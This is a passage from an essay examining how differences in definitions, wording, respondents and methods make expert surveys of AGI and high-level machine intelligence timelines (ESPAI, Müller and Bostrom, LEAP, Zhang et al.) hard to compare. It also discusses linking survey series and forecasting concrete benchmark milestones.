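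So 2050 is not the year by which the experts see an even chance of AGI. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. To put that back in, multiply:

*P*(by year *t*) = 0.8 × *P*(by year *t*, given that it happens before 2100)

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it multiplies one median by another, and any individual expert may not hold both views. But it is more comparable to the ESPAI date of 2042, which has no such condition.

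LEAP's date for AGI, 2057, is later than ESPAI's 2042, although on capability alone LEAP's AGI should come first. ESPAI's standard covers every task, including physical ones, which is more than LEAP requires of the machine, provided that "human workers" includes good ones. But LEAP also requires a company to sell the system and most of the panel to recognize it, and either could take years. The respondents also differ, because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

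These surveys do not show that experts became more pessimistic between December 2024 and May 2026. LEAP has better evidence on that point because it asked the same people the same question twice, so differences in wording or respondents cannot explain the change in their answers. The experts' average rating of how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technological importance, rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 the following spring.

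Even the institute's own summary changes the definition. A footnote to its post describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much harder standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone who copies the footnote will attach the panel's dates to an event the panel did not forecast.

### From 2040 to 2061

The best-known pair of dates in this literature is 2040, from Müller and Bostrom, and 2061, from the first ESPAI survey. Both teams called the event HLMI, so it is tempting to say that experts pushed it back by 21 years between 2013 and 2016. Nearly everything except the name had changed:

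| | Müller and Bostrom | ESPAI 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | late 2012 to 2013 | May and June 2016 |
| Amount of work | most professions | every task |
| Standard | at least as well as a typical human | better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Respondents | 170 responses, 72 of them from AGI conferences | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences |
| Answer format | fixed probabilities | half fixed probabilities, half fixed years |
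| Summary | median of the 50% answers | 50% point of the average curve |
| "Never" | left out | counted as an extremely late date |
| Just before the question | a list of research approaches | no such list |

A natural way to divide up the 21 years is to undo the changes one at a time, using results that differ in fewer respects. The format and the summary are the easiest to undo. AI Impacts reports that the plain median among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the way earlier surveys had asked, was 2057. That leaves 17 years for everything else, and there are two ways to cover them:

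| | Through the most-cited authors | Through Walsh's survey |
|---|---|---|
| All of Müller and Bostrom's responses | 2040 | 2040 |
| Mainstream AI researchers, same definition | 2050 (+10) | 2061 (+21) |
| ESPAI median, fixed probabilities | 2057 (+7) | 2057 (−4) |
| ESPAI headline | 2061 (+4) | 2061 (+4) |

The definition becomes harder in the third row. If the middle step is Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited authors, the harder definition seems to make the date seven years later. If it is Walsh's AI authors, who read the easier definition in 2017, the harder definition seems to make the date four years earlier, which makes no sense as an effect of the definition. Both comparisons use real results from mainstream researchers, but the estimated effects go in opposite directions.

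They disagree because each step changes more than the one thing it is labelled with. Walsh's respondents answered four years after Müller and Bostrom's, chose from a short list of dates, and had just judged 70 occupations. The most-cited authors were older than the ESPAI respondents and answered three years earlier, and there were only 29 of them. The standard error of a median on the logarithmic scale is about 1.25 × *σ* / √*n*, so with the standard deviation of 1.2 assumed in earlier sections, a median of 37 years from 29 people has a 95% range of about 21 to 64 years. Their median date of 2050 could therefore have been as early as 2034 or as late as 2077, and the ten-year step in the table may be noise.

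The mix of nationalities could matter just as much. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of 30 years among people who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America, though both groups read the same definition. A moderate change in the balance between these groups would move the headline forecast by several years. Müller and Bostrom did not ask where people had studied.

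Part of the gap might appear even if nobody had changed their mind about how far off HLMI was. Müller and Bostrom note that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. Someone who always predicts HLMI in 27 years would answer 2040 in a 2013 survey and 2043 in a 2016 survey. The predicted dates in the two surveys are 21 years apart, but the gap is 18 years when measured in years ahead (27 against 45).

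The four years attributed to format and summary are no more reliable, since they combine two changes that may partly cancel each other out. Nobody put both definitions to similar people in the same year, so the existing surveys can't establish how much the definition contributed.

### Do respondents track the definition?

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like comparison of definitions, though this was not their aim. Their 2019 definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, both in the share of tasks machines had to perform and in the worker they had to outperform, yet the combined forecast was 2060, 41 years ahead. The same method applied to the 2016 ESPAI answers gave 2058, 42 years ahead.

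If respondents take definitions seriously, this difference is surprisingly small. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do 99% of human tasks within 50 years, and 90% of tasks within 25 years. If relaxing "every task" to "over 90%" also halved the wait, the 2019 respondents should have said about 2040. By the sample-size formula used for the name experiment, detecting a halving requires only about 50 people per group, and Zhang and colleagues had 289 under the new definition.

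Gruetzemacher's respondents saw the thresholds in order, rising from 50% to 99%, so anyone paying attention had to give later dates for the higher ones. This shows that researchers can respond to a threshold when they can compare it with others, but Zhang's respondents saw only one definition.

The comparison between 2016 and 2019 also has several confounds. The respondents were different people, and three years had passed. The new question dropped the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which should make dates later and could offset part of the effect of the easier standard. It also replaced "high-level" with "human-level" in the name and moved the last date in the fixed-years format from 40 years to 50.

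Forecasts might also have moved to later dates in the meantime, and there is a hint that they did. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the old definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. If the field as a whole had shifted by the same 14 years, new respondents would have said 2072 under the old definition. They actually said 2060, so the easier definition would have taken 12 years off the forecast.

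That calculation depends heavily on the answers of 49 people. The shift was not statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from the 22 who answered in the fixed-years format, whose median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the other 27, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, a shift towards an earlier date. The new respondents also expected 13 of the 18 specific milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a general turn towards pessimism.

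The 2019 results could mean that respondents skimmed the definition and gave a date for a vague idea of human-level AI, or that they read it carefully while opinion shifted in the opposite direction. The first explanation is simpler and agrees with Walsh's result, but settling the matter would require a randomized comparison.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's report on their 2018 survey of the American public, argues that definitions matter little. The public's combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2026, 35 years before the ESPAI date, but the public had read an easier definition. The chapter argues that the gap is too large for the definition to explain, which is plausible, and that a pilot survey using ESPAI's definition had produced similar results. But the pilot definition it quotes describes computer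 systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", whereas ESPAI's requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since both definitions shown to the public were easier than ESPAI's, the pilot cannot show what the public would have forecast under ESPAI's definition.

### Results that change their name

People usually learn a survey's results from someone else's description. The table below lists some later descriptions on the left and the wording respondents read on the right.

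| Later description | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*: the poll was about "human-level machine intelligence" | a "high-level machine intelligence" that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" |
| Müller and Bostrom's own conclusion: AI will probably "reach overall human ability by 2040-50" | the same question |
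| A chart caption in Sandberg and Bostrom: "50% chance of AGI" | "human-level machine intelligence" that can replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks" |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*: 2047 appears among "expert forecasts for achieving artificial general intelligence" | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
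| The same report: full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment" | "Think feasibility, not adoption" |

AI Impacts took its wording from Bostrom's book, which had already renamed the event. The change of name matters little there because the page quotes the definition immediately afterwards. The page's table contains a more serious error. For the 100 most-cited authors, it lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, the figures for all four groups combined, instead of the original paper's 2024, 2050 and 2070. Anyone relying on the page would think that mainstream researchers gave the same dates as the AGI enthusiasts for a 10% and a 50% chance.

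"Overall human ability" is a higher standard than doing most professions as well as a typical worker. A machine could do that and still be very bad at the other professions, or at everything people do outside work. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave no date for a machine without such gaps.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, is more careful than most. It names HLMI, describes it as related but not identical to AGI, and reports both ESPAI dates. But it defines AGI as covering *most* economically valuable work, so AGI in that sense should arrive before HLMI, and the 2047 date for HLMI would be too late for AGI even if the ESPAI respondents were exactly right. The report also wrongly describes the question about full automation of labor as asking about economic deployment. The mistake is easy to make because deployment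 would explain the late date. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents had adoption in mind, but that would be a misreading of the question.

Leaving a result out can mislead as much as renaming it. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or for full automation of labor. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Two of the six were economics papers, including *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, whose subject makes the difference between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor important. The sample is small, but if articles that give one date were equally likely to give either, the chance that all six would give the HLMI date is 1 in 64.

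There are innocent reasons to quote only the 2047 date, since more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question and a date in the next century looks like a mistake. But a reader who sees only 2047 can't know that a similar question produced an answer 69 years later. Adamczewski addresses this by merging the answers to both questions into one forecast and quoting two points on it, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A simpler solution is to quote both dates with their definitions, which takes about two sentences.

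### Keeping an old question or writing a better one

Survey teams know about these problems, but the obvious remedy of never changing the question can preserve a flawed definition. AI Impacts rewrote Müller and Bostrom's definition in 2016 partly because it feared that people had taken the definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. If that fear was justified, keeping the old wording would have produced a consistent series of answers to a question that respondents misunderstood. The new wording made the question clearer, but the answers could no longer be compared directly with those from any earlier survey.

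AI Impacts has kept the same wording since making the change, so wording cannot explain the fall from 2060 to 2047 to 2042. This makes it the most trustworthy trend in the table. The 2026 LEAP question instead uses the term that is now most common and specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a cost limit, all of which ESPAI leaves open. It is easier to understand in 2026, but there are no earlier results to compare it with.

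A question's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. ESPAI compares machines with "human workers" without specifying a year. A programmer in 2016 worked largely without AI, while one today may delegate much of the work to it. If respondents picture a worker with AI tools, the standard rises as the tools improve. LEAP avoids this by using human performance in 2025 as the standard, as Zhang and colleagues had done with 2019. But a fixed year makes a question look dated after a few rounds, and the team then has to decide again whether to change it.

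When a team does change a definition, it helps to know which version is harder to meet. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be *feasible* for a leading lab, and the 2019 survey asked when someone would have *achieved it and made it public*. The new standard is harder because a lab might be able to reach a milestone but choose not to. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier forecast under the harder standard must therefore reflect a change of opinion, while a later one may be due entirely to the new wording. The forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved about 25 years earlier, so the new wording can't explain that shift.

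The 2024 ESPAI date of 2042 is earlier than Walsh's 2061, even though ESPAI's definition is harder to meet. A harder definition should lead to a later date, so the definition cannot explain the difference. The remaining explanations are a change of opinion, the choice of respondents and the methods. ESPAI's own date moved earlier between surveys, which suggests that a change of opinion explains much of the difference.

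### Linking an old series to a new one

A team that wants a better question without losing its history can ask both versions in one wave, giving each to a random half of the respondents. The two halves are alike on average, so the ratio between their answers shows how to convert one into the other. Here is an invented example, in years until a 50% chance:

| Wave | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
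| First | 36 | not asked |
| Second, random halves | 24 | 18 |
| Third | not asked | 15 |

Without the overlap, a reader would compare 24 with 15 and think that the forecast had fallen by nine years since the second wave. The link factor is

*r* = 18 / 24 = 0.75

so the 15 years in the third wave correspond to 15 / 0.75 = 20 years under the old wording. The forecast has fallen by four years, and the other five come from the new question. The factor works backwards as well, turning the 36 years of the first wave into 27.

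This is less demanding than the two-by-two name experiment described earlier. The new version can change the name, the definition and the instructions at once, because the team needs to know only the size of the total difference, not its causes.

The factor *r* has a wide margin of error. With 400 people in each half and the usual standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the logarithm of *r* is 1.2 × √(2/400), or about 0.085. The 95% interval for *r* is therefore 0.64 to 0.89, which puts the converted figure for the third wave between 17 and almost 24 years. Four hundred people per half would hardly be enough to show that opinion had moved at all. Quadrupling the sample would halve the error. A second change of wording would need its own link, and the errors would accumulate.

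A single overlap also cannot show whether the two wordings differ by a ratio or by a fixed number of years. In the example, the new wording lowers the figure by a quarter, which is also six years. Subtracting six years instead of a quarter converts the third wave to 21 years rather than 20, a small difference, but converts the first wave to 30 rather than 27. The choice matters more the further a wave is from the overlap, and only another overlap can show which conversion is right.

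The ratio may also change over time. ESPAI has asked about both tasks and occupations in every round, so its results can be used to test how well an older ratio predicts a later answer. Multiplying the 2023 HLMI estimate by the 2016 ratio of 2.7 puts full automation of labor 64 years away, 29 years less than the survey's actual result of 93. The 2022 ratio of 3.8 gives 92 years, which is only one year off.

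The ratio between the expected waits for an easier and a harder standard must eventually change. Once machines can do 90% of tasks, the wait for a 90% standard is zero, however long people expect the last 10% to take. The ratio therefore needs re-estimating more often as the easier standard gets closer.

Linking cannot make the older surveys comparable, because nobody in 2016 gave one random half of a group of researchers Müller and Bostrom's definition and the other half ESPAI's. A team could run that experiment now, but it would measure the responses of researchers who have seen ten more years of AI development.

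### Concrete milestones

A survey can avoid differences in terminology by asking about specific events, such as an AI system reaching a given score on a named test. Such a question means the same thing whether respondents call the broader goal AGI or HLMI, and their forecasts can usually be checked soon enough to see who was right.

The AI Digest volunteers, for example, forecast the best AI scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025:

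| Benchmark | Score when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Epoch AI could check the volunteers' forecasts against results within a year, whereas no HLMI forecast has ever been checked that way. The volunteers were close on two questions, too high on one and too low on two, though some of them answered before a new model raised three of the starting scores.

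Professional panels have been too cautious about near-term AI performance. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard tier of a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI performance outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

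Forecasts of milestones also depend on wording. The 2016 survey asked about a song "good enough to reach" the American Top 40, while the 2019 survey asked about a song that reaches it, and reaching it depends on marketing as well as music. Milestones can also be missed for reasons unrelated to ability. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020. In 2022 it still had not, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large lab had tried. Other milestones are removed before they can be reached. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI abolished the category before the year ended.

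The more basic difficulty is inferring people's answers to the general question from their forecasts of milestones. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between when people expected specific milestones and when they expected human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree by decades about HLMI if one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard. The AI Digest volunteers' revenue forecast gives some support to that view. They expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

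A survey could connect questions about milestones to general forecasts by asking for the general forecast twice, once without any added assumption and once assuming that AI reaches a named milestone by a named date. If a respondent's date for HLMI moves from 2045 to 2035 under that assumption, the respondent treats the milestone as evidence that HLMI is closer, and a later survey can check whether the forecast changed once AI reached the milestone. If the date stays at 2045, the milestone may still be worth tracking for its own sake, but asking about it can't replace asking about HLMI.
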